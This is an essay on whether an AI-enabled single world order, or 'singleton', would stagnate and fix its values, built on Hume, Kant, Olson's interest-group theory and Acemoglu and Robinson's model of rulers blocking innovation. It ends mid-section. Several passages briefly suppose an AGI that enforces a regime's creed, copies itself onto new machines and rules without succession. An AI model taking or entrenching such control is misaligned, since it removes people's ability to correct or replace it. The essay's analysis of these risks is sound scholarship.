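# Would a Single AI-Enabled World Order Stagnate and Fix Its Values?

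## The question and the argument behind it

A single global order has one decision-making authority at the top and no independent rival to it. No such order has ever existed, but several writers on advanced artificial intelligence think AI could produce one, since a state, a company or a machine with a large enough lead could stop everyone else from catching up. Such an order might end wars and arms races. It might also accumulate entrenched interest groups, stop innovating and lock in its values, with nobody outside to overtake it or show its people another way of living.

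The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave such an order its usual name, "singleton", a word he took from set theory, where it means a set with one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He also saw real advantages in a good singleton, which could solve problems that independent powers may never solve among themselves, such as arms races.

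### Forms the order could take

One state might grow strong enough to dominate all the others. The result could be a world dictatorship, though the dominant state might equally be a democracy at home.

States might instead negotiate a federation with a common legislature, executive and courts. In *Perpetual Peace*, Immanuel Kant thought such a "world republic" correct in theory, but he expected states to refuse it and settle for an alliance against war. Such an alliance is not a single global order, because its members keep their independence and submit to no common law.

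Rule could also fall to one AI system, or to the small group that controls it. Bostrom pointed out that a superintelligent machine in this position could be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions and otherwise leaving people alone. He also counted some stranger cases as singletons, such as a world in which every advanced culture adopts the same values, or one in which everybody follows a single self-enforcing moral code. The worry about interest groups applies less to those cases, because they need no central offices or budgets for such groups to capture.

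The form of a single world order affects where trouble is likely to arise. If one state dominated, its officials, soldiers and firms would probably be the privileged groups. In a federation, the member governments could become the entrenched interests, each protecting its own position in negotiations. An AI system in charge might have no career to protect and no friends to reward, but groups beneath it could still compete to shape its instructions, and whoever set its goals would have had enormous influence over everyone else's future.

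### Terms that are easy to confuse

External competition is pressure on a political order from independent outsiders who could conquer it, outgrow it, or attract its people and ideas. East Germany's government faced external competition in 1989, when East Germans left for the West. Internal competition is rivalry among parties, regions, firms or thinkers inside one political order, as when two parties contest an election. A single global order has no external competition by definition, but it could have a great deal of internal competition or almost none.

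Stagnation means a lasting fall in the rate of technological or institutional improvement. A country that keeps its harvests and hospitals at the same comfortable level for two centuries, and invents next to nothing, has stagnated. Decline means things get worse, as they did in Britain after Roman rule ended and towns emptied. People who suffer in a decline tend to look for someone to blame. Comfortable stagnation may give nobody a reason to act, so it could plausibly last longer.

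Value ossification is the gradual loss of a society's ability to revise its moral and political values, whether or not anyone intends it. This could happen if schools taught the founders' doctrine for so long that scholars no longer thought of disputing it. Value lock-in is a much stronger condition, in which particular values will very probably remain in force for an extremely long time. For example, a regime might write its creed into the goals of an AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can), which then enforces the creed and copies itself onto new machines as the old ones wear out. A shock can still lead an ossified society to change its values, but is very unlikely to do so under lock-in.

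Technology and values can also change independently. A world order might build better machines every year while forbidding anyone to question its moral code, or it might allow free debate about ethics for centuries while its engineering barely advanced.

### From neighbouring states to the singleton

The argument is much older than AI. In *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742), David Hume wrote that nothing favours learning more than several neighbouring, independent states connected by commerce and policy. He thought rivalry between neighbours was an obvious reason, but he put more weight on how small territories limit power and authority. He argued that everyone in a small state hears of an act of oppression at once. In a large state, a ruler can oppress a distant province before the others notice, and each discontented province is afraid to act first because it doesn't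 know what the others intend.

Hume used "authority" to mean intellectual reputation, which he thought was as dangerous to free inquiry as political power. A famous doctrine spreads easily within one country but meets resistance abroad from people who have different prejudices and are jealous of their neighbours. The French were strongly drawn to Descartes's philosophy, and other nations found its weaknesses. The most severe scrutiny of Newton's theory also came from foreigners.

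China was Hume's contrasting case. He thought that its considerable stock of learning should have developed further over so many centuries, but that China was one vast empire with one language and one law, so the authority of a teacher such as Confucius spread easily throughout it, and later generations lacked the boldness to dispute what their ancestors had accepted. This amounts to stagnation and value ossification together, without decline. Hume offered it only as "one natural reason" for slow progress, and he had warned earlier in the essay that chance plays a large part in the history of science because so few people do the work. He also suggested, half-seriously, that interruptions in learning might do good by breaking the hold of old authorities, if they did not destroy so many books.

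Little of this depends on war. In Hume's account, borders help mainly by keeping power and opinion from spreading unchecked, and strong enough divisions inside a single world order might have some of the same effect.

Kant was concerned with freedom more than learning. In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to his essay on peace, he argued that many separate states are better than one power that absorbs the rest into a "universal monarchy", even though having separate states is itself a condition of war. He thought that laws lose force as a government extends its territory, and that a "soulless despotism" first stifles the seeds of good and then falls into anarchy. He wanted a peace that rests on an equilibrium of powers in "liveliest competition".

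Kant's readers disagree about what he was objecting to. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he opposed only the violent creation of a world state, and Arthur Ripstein reads the warning about despotism as a rejection of colonialism. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, replies that whether a state is despotic depends on how it governs now, and that Kant accepted that civil societies had usually begun in violence. Fang thinks Kant saw the danger in the world state itself, for two reasons. Its affairs are so remote from ordinary life that citizens lose interest in discussing them, and its ruler has no rivals to fear. A ruler with rivals needs wealth to be strong, and wealth requires enterprise, which requires some freedom. People can then use that freedom to educate themselves and press for reform. Kant made the argument about rivals almost explicitly when he called the danger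 of war the only thing that still moderates despotism. He wrote that in an essay about a decade older than the one on peace, so it supports Fang's reading but does not quite settle the matter.

Bostrom's version is the most explicit about which corrective pressures would be lost. He wrote that if one state among many stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it, invade it or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, technology may filter in from elsewhere, and more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of these processes would operate in a bad singleton.

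Bostrom and Kant disagree about how long a bad world state would last, and AI changes the old argument most on this point. Kant expected such a state to break down into anarchy. Bostrom thought that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might let a singleton suppress every internal challenger and remain stable forever.

Later writers have applied the point to values. The economist Robin Hanson's review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's argument, from his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, that if one value system became dominant everywhere, the absence of conflict and competition would remove one reason for values to change. A later essay, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, lists AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power among the events that are fairly likely in the coming decades and could have extremely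 persistent effects. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that if one organisation controlled AGI, the results could include both value lock-in and institutional stagnation. Its support for the stagnation claim is thin. It appeals to the tendency of large institutions to expand their missions until they stifle progress, and its only example is research ethics boards.

### The argument in five premises

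Set out in full, the worry looks like this:

1. Stable political orders accumulate distributional coalitions, the economist Mancur Olson's term for organised groups that seek a larger share of income for their members rather than more income for all.
2. These coalitions slow technological and institutional innovation.
3. External competition is what checks the coalitions or removes them.
4. A single global order built with AI would lack external competition and any substitute for it.
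5. The order's values would harden along with its institutions.

Premises 1 to 4 together imply stagnation. An order could also stagnate for another reason, such as having already made the easy discoveries, but then a lack of rivals would not be the cause.

World government might well make premise 1 more pressing. One reader of *Singleton*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the risks and benefits of a one-world government, objected that conflicts between states would persist under such a government, probably as conflicts between interest groups.

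Premise 3 combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the threat of war checks groups that block change. For example, a king who fears a stronger neighbour may overrule a guild that is blocking a new machine, even if no war follows. The second is that defeat removes such groups, as when an occupying army abolishes the guild. Either effect could be large while the other is small.

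Premise 4 is true by definition when it says that a single world order has no rivals, so the dispute is over whether anything could substitute for them. Bostrom himself suggested that a good singleton might deliberately maintain an "internal ecology" of different societies. He also called it a mistake to assume that every singleton would be as rigid and unimaginative as people expect large bureaucracies to be. An authority with no rivals could choose to stay open in these ways, but it is less clear that it would have a lasting reason to, because the groups that an internal ecology threatened would have strong reasons to oppose it.

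Premise 5 supports value ossification at most. Lock-in also requires that no later shock or change of heart could undo the hardening, and the case for that depends on particular technical routes. In his review, Hanson argues that even an immortal ruler need not have stable values, since firms, cities and nations can outlive any person and their values still change greatly. He adds that values could also settle down in a world full of rivals, if long competition made the "fittest" values the most common ones. External competition therefore doesn't guarantee open values, though Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster if central powers regulated the competition.

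### Why nobody can test the argument directly

No past order has covered the whole world, so the question cannot be tested directly. *Singleton* considers the nearest analogues: Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, some periods of Chinese history, and the heart of the Roman Empire at times when it was neither expanding nor under threat and its citizens believed that nothing beyond their borders mattered. None of them fits well. The best case to study would be a large, isolated and recent democracy, but there has never been one.

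The missing cases also make the historical record harder to interpret. The post reports an informal impression from history that dictatorships are not very stable. But those dictatorships had neighbours, and the post also raises the question of whether the Eastern bloc regimes would have collapsed if their people had had nowhere to go, or whether Britain would have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without revolutionary France. Perhaps Britain would have done so faster. Because every regime on record had outsiders, it is difficult to say how much they contributed to its fall or reform.

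So the evidence has to come in pieces, and each kind can reach only some of the premises.

| Kind of evidence | Premises it can reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Growth statistics for long-stable and recently disrupted countries | 1 and 2 | Every country in the data had rivals |
| Defeats and occupations | 2 and 3 | Economies often grow fast after a war for other reasons |
| Closed societies | 2, 3 and 5 | Outsiders still existed and could force their way in |
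| Unified empires beside competing states | 3 and 5 | There are few cases, and they differ in much besides unity |
| Data and simulations on AI systems | 4 and 5 | Today's systems work in a world of many states |

Premise 4 has the weakest historical support. History can show what outside rivals did for earlier regimes and whether anything else ever served the same purpose. But whether AI would block every substitute for rivals, or supply a new one, depends on what the technology can do and who controls it.

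## How interest groups accumulate in stable societies

The first two premises come from two books by Olson (1932–1998). *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) is about why some groups manage to organise and others don't. *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) traces how this affects a whole economy over decades.

### From free riding to sclerosis

Olson started from the problem that members of any group with a common interest can benefit from its efforts without contributing. If a lobby wins higher farm prices, every farmer gains, including those who never paid the lobby. Olson (1993) noted in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that in a society of a million people, a typical person bears the whole cost of whatever he contributes to a common good but gets only about a millionth of the gain. So most people free ride, leaving others to pay, and the lobby may never form even though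 all of them would be better off with it.

Small groups organize more easily. In *Explaining the rain*, a review of Olson's theory and its tests, Heckelman notes that free riding is easier to monitor in a small group. Each member also gets a bigger share of the benefit. If three firms made all of a country's steel, the largest might find it worthwhile to pay for a whole campaign against imports, even if the other two contributed nothing. Olson called this "exploitation of the great by the small".

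To organise, large groups need what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards only for members or penalties for staying out. David Henderson's biography of Olson for Econlib gives the example of the Illinois Farm Bureau, which lobbied for farm subsidies and attracted members by offering them cheap car insurance. Ostracism and threats of violence can also push people to join. These incentives take time to set up, so small groups tend to organise first, and some very large ones, such as consumers, may never organise.

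In his 1982 book, Olson adds that economic growth is itself a public good, something people benefit from whether or not they helped pay for it. A group that campaigns for growth pays for the whole campaign but gets only a small share of the benefit, while a group that wins a privilege, such as a quota on imported steel, keeps most of the gain and leaves steel buyers with most of the cost. Olson therefore expected far more groups to seek privileges than growth. Over the decades, more of these groups overcome free riding, and money and talent go into winning privileges instead of into new technology. He called the resulting slowdown institutional sclerosis.

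A revolution or a lost war can destroy interest groups or cut their links to government, and the slow work of organising then has to start again. Olson's best-known examples were West Germany and Japan after 1945. But Heckelman points out that constant instability opens new opportunities for rent seeking (effort spent on capturing income instead of producing it). The theory therefore predicts the best growth where an upheaval is recent and people expect stability to follow.

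Olson drew nine implications from all this, and three of them matter most here:

- **Implication 2:** a stable society whose borders stay the same tends to build up more lobbies and cartels as time passes.
- **Implication 4:** on balance, these groups lower a society's efficiency and total income, and make its politics more divisive.
- **Implication 7:** distributional coalitions delay the adoption of new technology and the movement of resources when conditions change, which lowers growth.

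Implication 7 concerns the speed of adoption and does not imply that adoption ever stops. Implication 6, also listed in the blog post *Distributional coalitions slow down a society's capacity to adopt new technologies* (2014), partly explains the delay. Coalitions make decisions more slowly than the people and firms in them, and tend to have crowded agendas and bargaining tables.

Few researchers have tested Implication 2 directly, and there is some evidence against it. Unger and van Waarden (1999), in *Interest Associations and Economic Growth*, report that the number of associations has not risen over time, because mergers have reduced it. They also find that war strengthened coalitions and made them more comprehensive, whereas Olson thought war broke them up. These findings are a serious objection to his account of how groups accumulate, but they may be less of a problem for his account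 of what groups want, since he thought very broad organisations behave better than narrow ones.

### What a small share does to incentives

Suppose a group earns a share *s* of a society's income and wins a privilege worth *G* to its members. The privilege costs the society *L* in total, and everyone bears this loss in proportion to income. The group bears *s* × *L*, so it gains overall as long as *L* is less than *G*/*s*.

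A group that bears 1% of society's losses can benefit until those losses reach 100 times its gain. If the group gains $1 million and society loses $60 million, the group's share of the loss is $600,000, so it is still $400,000 better off. It has no selfish reason to stop until society is losing $100 million. Olson thought this roughly described the United States, where a typical lobby represents less than 1% of the country's capacity to earn income.

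In a single global order, the same group would have a much smaller share of the total. If its country has 4% of world income, the group has 1% of that, or 0.04%. The limit rises to 2,500 times the gain, so the group would accept a worldwide loss of up to $2.5 billion for the same $1 million.

That figure is an upper limit on the harm the group has reason to ignore, and most privileges would do much less harm. It also applies only when the harm is spread over the whole world. A rule that protects one city's taxi drivers mostly hurts that city, whoever governs the planet. The larger ratio matters for privileges that a world authority would grant everywhere at once, such as a licence that only existing firms could obtain.

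A privilege that raised a group's own income by 10% would stop benefiting the group once it cut everyone's income by 10%, whether the society was one country or the whole world. But in a larger society, a group that makes up a much smaller share of the population can do that much damage before its own losses cancel its gain, and there are many more groups of that size. A world made up of 25 such countries, each with 100 such groups, would have 2,500 of them.

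Olson's Implication 2 applies to societies with unchanged borders, but he thought that joining several jurisdictions into one weakened their existing coalitions. A guild that controls the market in one town loses that control when goods from other towns can come in, and it must organise with producers across the whole country to get it back. He gave the example of Britain, where the civil wars and the revolution of 1688–89 led to a stable national government and one large market, which weakened most of the older coalitions. He thought free trade had a similar effect, since foreign competitors undermine domestic cartels.

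So a world government might begin with a burst of growth as national lobbies lost influence. How long it lasted would depend on who could organise at the new scale. Millions of workers in a hundred countries would face a worse free-rider problem than before, but a handful of global firms or the two dozen largest member governments of a federation would not, because these groups are small and many of their members would already know each other. The benefit would also come only once, because there would be no more jurisdictions to merge and no foreign producers to undercut a worldwide cartel.

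### Rulers with a large stake

The same arithmetic gives a reason for optimism about anyone with a large share. Olson called such a share an encompassing interest, meaning a stake in society big enough that its holder suffers much of any harm he does to it.

His main illustration came from China in the 1920s, when warlords held much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed the people in his territory heavily year after year, and Olson was puzzled to read that they mostly preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed. Olson reasoned that a roving bandit takes everything, since whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit, so people have little reason to produce. A "stationary bandit" who monopolises theft in one place does better by taking only part of what people earn, so that they keep working and saving. He also gains from protecting them and paying for public goods that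 raise the income he taxes.

Suppose a ruler collects a third of national income in taxes. He will keep spending on public goods until the last dollar he spends raises national income by three dollars, since he gets one of the three. By the same reasoning, he will stop raising taxes when the last dollar he collects costs the country three. That is far from ideal for his subjects, but a lobby with a 1% share of national income would keep taking more until the last dollar it gained cost the country a hundred.

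A ruling majority in a democracy should be even more restrained than an autocrat, because its members also earn income in the market and lose some of it when taxes discourage production. In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1996) proved that in their model such a majority always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat does. A majority that earns a large enough fraction of market income, which they called a "super-encompassing" interest, redistributes nothing to itself and provides the ideal level of public goods.

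| Who benefits from the policy | Share of society's income | Loss to society at which the last dollar stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby from a country with 4% of world income, in a world order | 0.04% | $2,500 |
| The same lobby in its own country | 1% | $100 |
| Autocrat who takes a third in taxes | 33% | $3 |
| Majority that earns three-fifths in the market and transfers a fifth to itself | 80% | $1.25 |

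A lobby's share of total income shrinks when its country becomes part of a larger society, but a ruler's does not. Someone who collected a third of the world's income would have the same reason to encourage growth as a king who collected a third of one country's. He might also waste less. Olson thought autocrats harmed society mostly because they wanted military power, prestige and more territory, and a world ruler would have no foreign armies to match and no territory left on Earth to conquer.

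This is a real argument that a secure world ruler would favour growth, but it depends on several conditions, including a long time horizon. An autocrat who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year, so he behaves like a roving bandit again. Even a patient autocrat has trouble persuading people to invest, because no independent court can hold him to a promise. He will also die, and most dictatorships leave the succession uncertain because anyone with the power to install his successor could also remove him. Olson concluded that fast growth under dictatorship lasts only for the reign of one or two dictators. A world ruler would be safe from foreign conquest but not from coups, old age or foolish heirs. If the ruler were an AI system that did not age, succession might no longer be a problem, but its subjects would still have no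 independent court to hold it to its promises.

The argument also leaves open who else might hold a large stake. Woodruff (2001), in a review of Olson's last book, *Power and Prosperity*, objects that a super-encompassing interest need not belong to a majority. A few oligarchs who earned most of a country's market income would also have little reason to tax their poorer customers. The same would be true of a company that owned most of the world's AI-run production, but low taxes would do little to help people who had little left to tax.

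Broad organisations may also fight over wealth instead of creating it. Olson attributed Sweden's good postwar growth partly to its labour federation, which included practically all unionised manual workers and so had to consider the damage that narrow demands would do. But Rasch and Sørensen (1986), in *Organizational Behavior and Economic Growth*, used game theory and the case of Norway to ask whether comprehensive organisations always have stronger reasons to create wealth than to fight over it, and could not conclude that they do. Such organisations can face free-rider problems with one another, and some small groups in Norway seemed quite likely to choose productive strategies.

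### Subordinates who collude

A ruler's good incentives are of little use if the people who carry out the orders do not share them. In *The Devolution of Centrally Planned Economies*, Murrell and Olson estimated that communist economies did relatively well early in the post-war period, given their room to catch up, and then fell behind market economies. Their explanation is that a dictator with an encompassing interest can bring rapid growth at first, but his subordinates eventually learn to collude, above all by limiting what they tell him. They thought the resulting sclerosis was worse than in market economies.

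Factory managers under central planning wanted easy targets, so they had a reason to hide how much their factories could make. Planners could still find out from the complaints of suppliers and customers, and from rival factories that promised more output to win resources. Over the years, managers found they gained more by covering for one another, and the planners lost both sources of information. By the late 1980s, on Olson's account, state enterprises were passing almost nothing on to the Soviet government.

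Woodruff disputes the history, arguing that ministries were already effective lobbies under Stalin and that unofficial exchange outside the plan was as widespread in the 1930s as in the 1980s. If so, growing collusion can't explain the decline, and he prefers accounts in which the Soviet economy suffered because it became harder to keep running it the same way. His evidence weakens Murrell and Olson's claim about timing. It also gives little support to the hope that a strong ruler can keep special interests down, since by his account they had influence from the start.

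For a single global order, this is probably a better reason for doubt than the ruler's own greed. The ruler would have more subordinates to watch than any government in history and no foreign economy to check their reports against. Better monitoring might make up for that, but a large tax share alone would not.

### How Olson changed his mind

Olson's earlier and later views of stability are in tension. In 1982 he thought long stability let coalitions accumulate and upheaval cleared them away. After communism fell in Europe, he praised the stability that a single autocrat provides. Rose-Ackerman (2003), in *Was Mancur a Maoist*, calls this "a real inconsistency" in his thinking about stability and change.

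The two stories can be partly reconciled. The bandit story compares order with anarchy, and the sclerosis story compares an old order with a young one, so both could be right if order is good for growth at first and worse later. Murrell and Olson said roughly this about communism. But the stories conflict over a ruler who expects to last for centuries. He has every reason to invest because his horizon is so long, but the groups below him also have centuries to organise.

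Olson's last book, *Power and Prosperity*, published posthumously in 2000, moved further from the idea that only upheaval helps. Rosser, in *The rise and decline of Mancur Olson's view*, describes this as a turn towards democracy. Olson now held that lasting growth depends on secure individual rights and freedom from predation by private groups or the state, under what he called a market-augmenting government. Rosser thinks one likely cause of the change was Margaret Thatcher's Britain. Britain had been Olson's main example of a stable country slowed by interest groups, but then an elected government broke much of their power without invasion or revolution.

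Thatcher's reforms matter a good deal for premise 3 because they suggest that internal politics can sometimes weaken interest groups as a lost war does. Olson had hoped for something like this in 1982, when he ended his book by suggesting that voters who understood the problem might repeal special-interest laws. But British voters in 1979 could see that West Germany and other countries had been growing faster, so the reforms don't show that a country would renew itself if it had no others to compare itself with.

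### What happens if incumbents never age

Olson's coalitions slow new technology partly as a by-product of pursuing other goals, but in some cases blocking it is their only aim. Workers with older typesetting skills, for example, delayed computerised typesetting in several industrialised countries. The economists Per Krusell and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull modelled a whole economy in which people vote on whether to allow such changes.

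*Choosing Not To Grow*, an early draft by Krusell and Rios-Rull (1992), sets out the mechanism. In its model, people live for three periods. Anyone who works with one technology for two periods can manage it in the third, and managers earn more when more young people work for them. A new technology draws young people away to study it, so managers and those training to become managers want to ban it. The young want it allowed because they have no skills to protect. Older unskilled workers also want it allowed, because they face less competition for jobs when young people leave to study.

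Each of the three generations has a size of 1. Suppose the economy is growing and a fraction *φ* of each generation is on the path to management. The middle-aged and old on that path cast 2*φ* votes against new technology, and everyone else casts the remaining 3 − 2*φ* in favour. Those in favour have a majority as long as *φ* is below three-quarters. When nothing new has arrived for a while, the middle-aged cast the deciding votes. They would like less competition for jobs today, but they will soon be managers and will then want plenty of workers. In the draft's worked example, they vote for the ban on new technology.

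That example has three people in each generation and 28 possible distributions of skills. The economy ends in permanent stagnation if it starts from 16 of them and in permanent growth if it starts from the other 12, although each new technology is 2.2 times as productive as the last. A stagnant economy that lifts the ban for one period soon returns to stagnation, but a growing economy that imposes the ban for one period stops growing permanently.

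The published version, Krusell and Ríos-Rull (1996), *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth*, has a more hopeful result. The economy goes through a long cycle in which people who profited from the last innovation gain enough political influence to prohibit the next one, and innovation returns only as they retire or die. Olson relied on upheaval to remove entrenched interests, but this model requires no foreign rival or war.

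Some incumbents might never age, such as a corporation, an AI system that others can copy and maintain, or people with access to radical life extension. The draft's definition of equilibrium covers agents who live forever, but Krusell and Ríos-Rull do not solve that case. The simplest guess is that with such incumbents the cycle would stop in its stagnant phase, because the event that ends each ban would never happen.

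That guess is premature, because the old in the model oppose change for lack of time to benefit from it, and an incumbent who never ages would always have time. Suppose that retraining takes two periods and raises earnings 2.2-fold, as in the draft, and that an incumbent earns 1 per period from the old technology and nothing while retraining. Ignoring discounting and any change in wages, an incumbent with three periods left would earn 3 by staying put and only 2.2 by retraining. With four periods left, it would earn 4 by staying and 4.4 by retraining. An ageless incumbent might still skip some innovations to avoid constant retraining, which would slow growth but not end it.

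Compensation could have a similar effect. In the model, the winners from a new technology cannot pay the losers to accept it, but according to the draft, allowing richer schemes for such payments might fundamentally change the predictions. A very productive world economy could afford to pay displaced firms and workers generously, but they would have to trust that the payments would continue.

An incumbent's support for a ban on new technology depends a lot on whether it expects to keep its position. A worker can retrain, and a firm may be able to buy the technology, but someone whose income comes from holding power may not regain that power after losing it. A longer life makes that person's loss larger, which gives them a stronger reason to keep the ban.

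## When rulers block innovation, and what a foreign threat changes

A society can pay a displaced typesetter to retrain, but it can't reliably compensate a ruler for losing power, because whoever replaces him can break the promise. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson build on this problem in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002). They argue that rulers may block a technology that would make the whole country richer, themselves included, because it would also make them easier to replace. They call this the political replacement effect.

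Olson's coalitions resist change to protect their incomes. Acemoglu and Robinson think power matters more, because a group that keeps its power can use it to take a share of the gains. British landowners, for example, accepted industrialisation even though it hurt land values, and they kept governing the country for most of the nineteenth century.

### How the model works

The model has one ruler, a large number of citizens and an endless supply of people who could take the ruler's place. "Technology" means anything that raises output, including better courts and more secure property. Each period has five steps:

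1. The ruler decides whether to allow a new technology, which costs nothing and multiplies output by α.
2. Chance determines how much it would cost the citizens to replace him.
3. The citizens keep him or replace him.
4. If there is a new ruler, he makes his own decision about the technology.
5. Whoever is now in power collects taxes.

Citizens can hide part of what they produce, which limits taxes, and every ruler taxes up to that limit. A ruler who loses office gets nothing from then on.

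The cost of replacing the ruler is a random fraction of output. It is equally likely to fall anywhere between µ − ½ and µ + ½ if he has innovated, or between γµ − ½ and γµ + ½ if he has blocked innovation. Here µ is his incumbency advantage, and γ, which is at least 1, measures how much of that advantage an innovation erodes. With γ = 3, a ruler who blocks has three times the advantage of one who innovates. The cost can be negative, since removing an incompetent ruler may be a gain in itself.

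A new ruler always innovates, because he has already survived the period's only challenge. So citizens who remove a ruler for blocking also get the technology, and they will put up with any cost below α − 1, which is what the technology adds to output. They remove a ruler who has innovated only when the cost is negative. His chance of keeping power is therefore ½ + µ if he innovates and ½ + γµ − (α − 1) if he blocks. Some values of µ and γ would take these numbers outside the range of a probability, so let P[*h*] stand for *h* limited to the range 0 to 1. The ruler innovates when

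αP[½ + µ] ≥ P[½ + γµ − (α − 1)].

The left side is his chance of keeping power multiplied by the larger output he could then tax. The right side is his chance of keeping power over an economy that hasn't grown. Suppose the technology raises output by 10% (α = 1.1) and γ is 3:

| Incumbency advantage µ | Chance of keeping power if he innovates | Value of innovating | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
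| 0 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Innovate |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.66 | 0.70 | Block |
| 0.2 | 70% | 0.77 | 1.00 | Block |
| 0.35 | 85% | 0.94 | 1.00 | Block |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Innovate |

A ruler with no advantage innovates because citizens would probably remove him if he didn't. A ruler with an advantage of µ = 0.5 is safe whatever he does, so he innovates for the extra revenue. Rulers block innovation only when µ is between about 0.08 and 0.41, where they have a position worth protecting and innovation puts it at risk.

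The damage varies a lot within that range. At µ = 0.1, a ruler who blocks loses power in 30% of periods, and each successor introduces a new technology when he takes over, then starts blocking too. At µ = 0.2 and above, a ruler who blocks never loses power, and technology permanently stops improving.

All of this depends on innovation weakening rulers. The published version of the paper, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), gives three reasons why it might. New technology can enrich a rival group, as factories enriched industrialists, who then had money to spend on politics. It can also cause unrest in unexpected places, so a ruler who used to concentrate his soldiers in a few dangerous regions has to spread them thinly. And a ruler who has survived many challenges is probably well suited to the conditions he has faced, but innovation can change those conditions in ways that may suit somebody else.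 All three could apply inside a single global order, since none requires a foreign country.

### Adding a foreign threat

Suppose the ruler learns that another country may invade in the next period, and that an invasion would remove him. The invader's technology is δ times as advanced as his own was before his decision, and φ measures how severe the threat is. His chance of escaping invasion is P[α/(φδ)] if he innovates and P[1/(φδ)] if he blocks, because a more productive country is harder to conquer. He now innovates when

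αP[½ + µ] × P[α/(φδ)] ≥ P[½ + γµ − (α − 1)] × P[1/(φδ)].

With φδ = 1.5, innovating raises a ruler's chance of escaping invasion from 67% to 73%. That is enough to make a ruler at µ = 0.35 innovate instead of block, since innovating is now worth 0.69 to him and blocking 0.67. A ruler at µ = 0.2 still blocks, because blocking is worth 0.67 and innovating 0.56. The range of µ in which rulers block shrinks by a little over a third, to between about 0.11 and 0.33.

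Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that a more severe threat makes blocking less likely, but in their formula this effect has a limit. Once φδ exceeds α, further increases reduce both chances of escape in the same proportion, so a ruler who faces φδ = 5 makes the same choice as one who faces 1.5. A 10% improvement can't do much for a country that a far stronger neighbour is about to overrun. The threat has more effect when a bigger improvement is available, as it was for countries that could import railways and modern factories all at once. One of their examples is Japan, which industrialised rapidly after American warships arrived in 1853.

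If every foreign rival disappeared, φδ would fall to zero and the range of blocking would widen again. But the ruler's advantage, µ, would probably increase, because he could no longer lose a war and his opponents at home could no longer get help from abroad. A rise from 0.35 to 0.45 would move him from blocking to innovating, while a rise from 0.05 to 0.2 would move him from innovating to blocking. Having no rivals would remove one reason to innovate, but it might also remove the insecurity that makes rulers afraid of innovation, so the model doesn't predict in general whether such a ruler would innovate.

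### What "secure" has to mean

The hopeful case requires a ruler who would remain secure after innovating, a stricter condition than being secure today. The rulers at µ = 0.2 and µ = 0.5 are both certain to keep power as long as nothing changes, so an observer could not tell them apart by their record. If they innovated, however, one would face a 30% risk of losing power and the other would face none. A world government that had kept order for a century could be in either position.

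Real innovations also differ in how much they threaten a ruler, but the model uses a single γ for all of them. At µ = 0.2 and α = 1.1, the ruler allows any innovation with γ below 1.85 and blocks the rest. He might welcome better crops and vaccines while banning a technology that helps people organise. In the early nineteenth century, the Prussian state was mainly interested in industry that had military uses. Changes to political institutions, such as freer elections, are probably the most dangerous to a ruler. A ruler secure enough to allow rapid technical progress could therefore still refuse them, which is one way values could ossify without technological stagnation.

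Innovation is also free in the model. A secure ruler accepts a technology that costs him nothing, but he may not pay to develop one because, like Olson's stationary bandit, he would collect only part of the gain. The technology in the model also already exists, as railways did when Russia's rulers were deciding whether to build them. A single global order would have no other country to copy, so a ruler with no reason to block innovation would be a weaker guarantee of progress than in nineteenth-century Europe.

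In the basic model, tax revenue is the ruler's only reason to want power. Acemoglu and Robinson then add a fixed rent from office, *R*, which does not grow with technology. They had in mind aristocrats' income from land and serfs, but prestige might work in a similar way. A ruler at µ = 0.45 will normally accept a 5% risk of losing power in exchange for 10% more tax revenue. If *R* is much larger than his tax revenue, the extra revenue is too small to justify the risk of losing both, so he blocks innovation. With a discount factor of 0.9 (he values next year's income at 90% of this year's), he starts to block once *R* is more than about 2.2 times his tax revenue. When *R* is extremely large, the range in which he blocks in the example widens to between µ = 0.05 and µ = 0.5.

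Even large rents would not lead a ruler to block innovation when µ is above 0.5, because innovation still could not endanger him. A less secure ruler could have a great deal to lose in a single global order, because he would have no foreign country to flee to if deposed and his office would be worth more than any in history.

In this version of the model, a country can become productive enough that its rulers stop blocking, because *R* stays fixed while tax revenue grows with technology. Better education brings that point closer by raising the value of new technology, although Acemoglu and Robinson note that rulers may neglect schooling for the same reason they block innovation, since educated people find it easier to organise against them. But while rulers are still blocking, technology improves only when someone replaces them, so a country whose ruler is perfectly safe as long as he blocks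 will never become productive enough for him to stop.

Finally, the ruler in the model decides alone. The Ottoman sultan Selim III began military, tax and economic reforms in 1792, partly because of the threat from Russia. Judges, soldiers and other established groups felt threatened by the reforms and joined forces to depose him in 1807. A later sultan could restart the reforms in 1826 only after further defeats abroad and a partial victory over the janissaries, the soldiers who had opposed them. Selim had the incentive to innovate that the model predicts, but he lacked the power to act on it. A foreign threat does only a limited amount to encourage innovation when the people who feel it cannot overrule those blocking change, and Olson's theory may be the better guide to such cases.

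### Britain, Russia and Austria-Hungary

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why some European countries industrialised so much earlier than others. They cite Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrialisation per person, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. From 1800 to 1913, Britain went from 16 to 115 and Germany from 8 to 85, but Austria-Hungary went only from 7 to 32 and Russia from 6 to 20.

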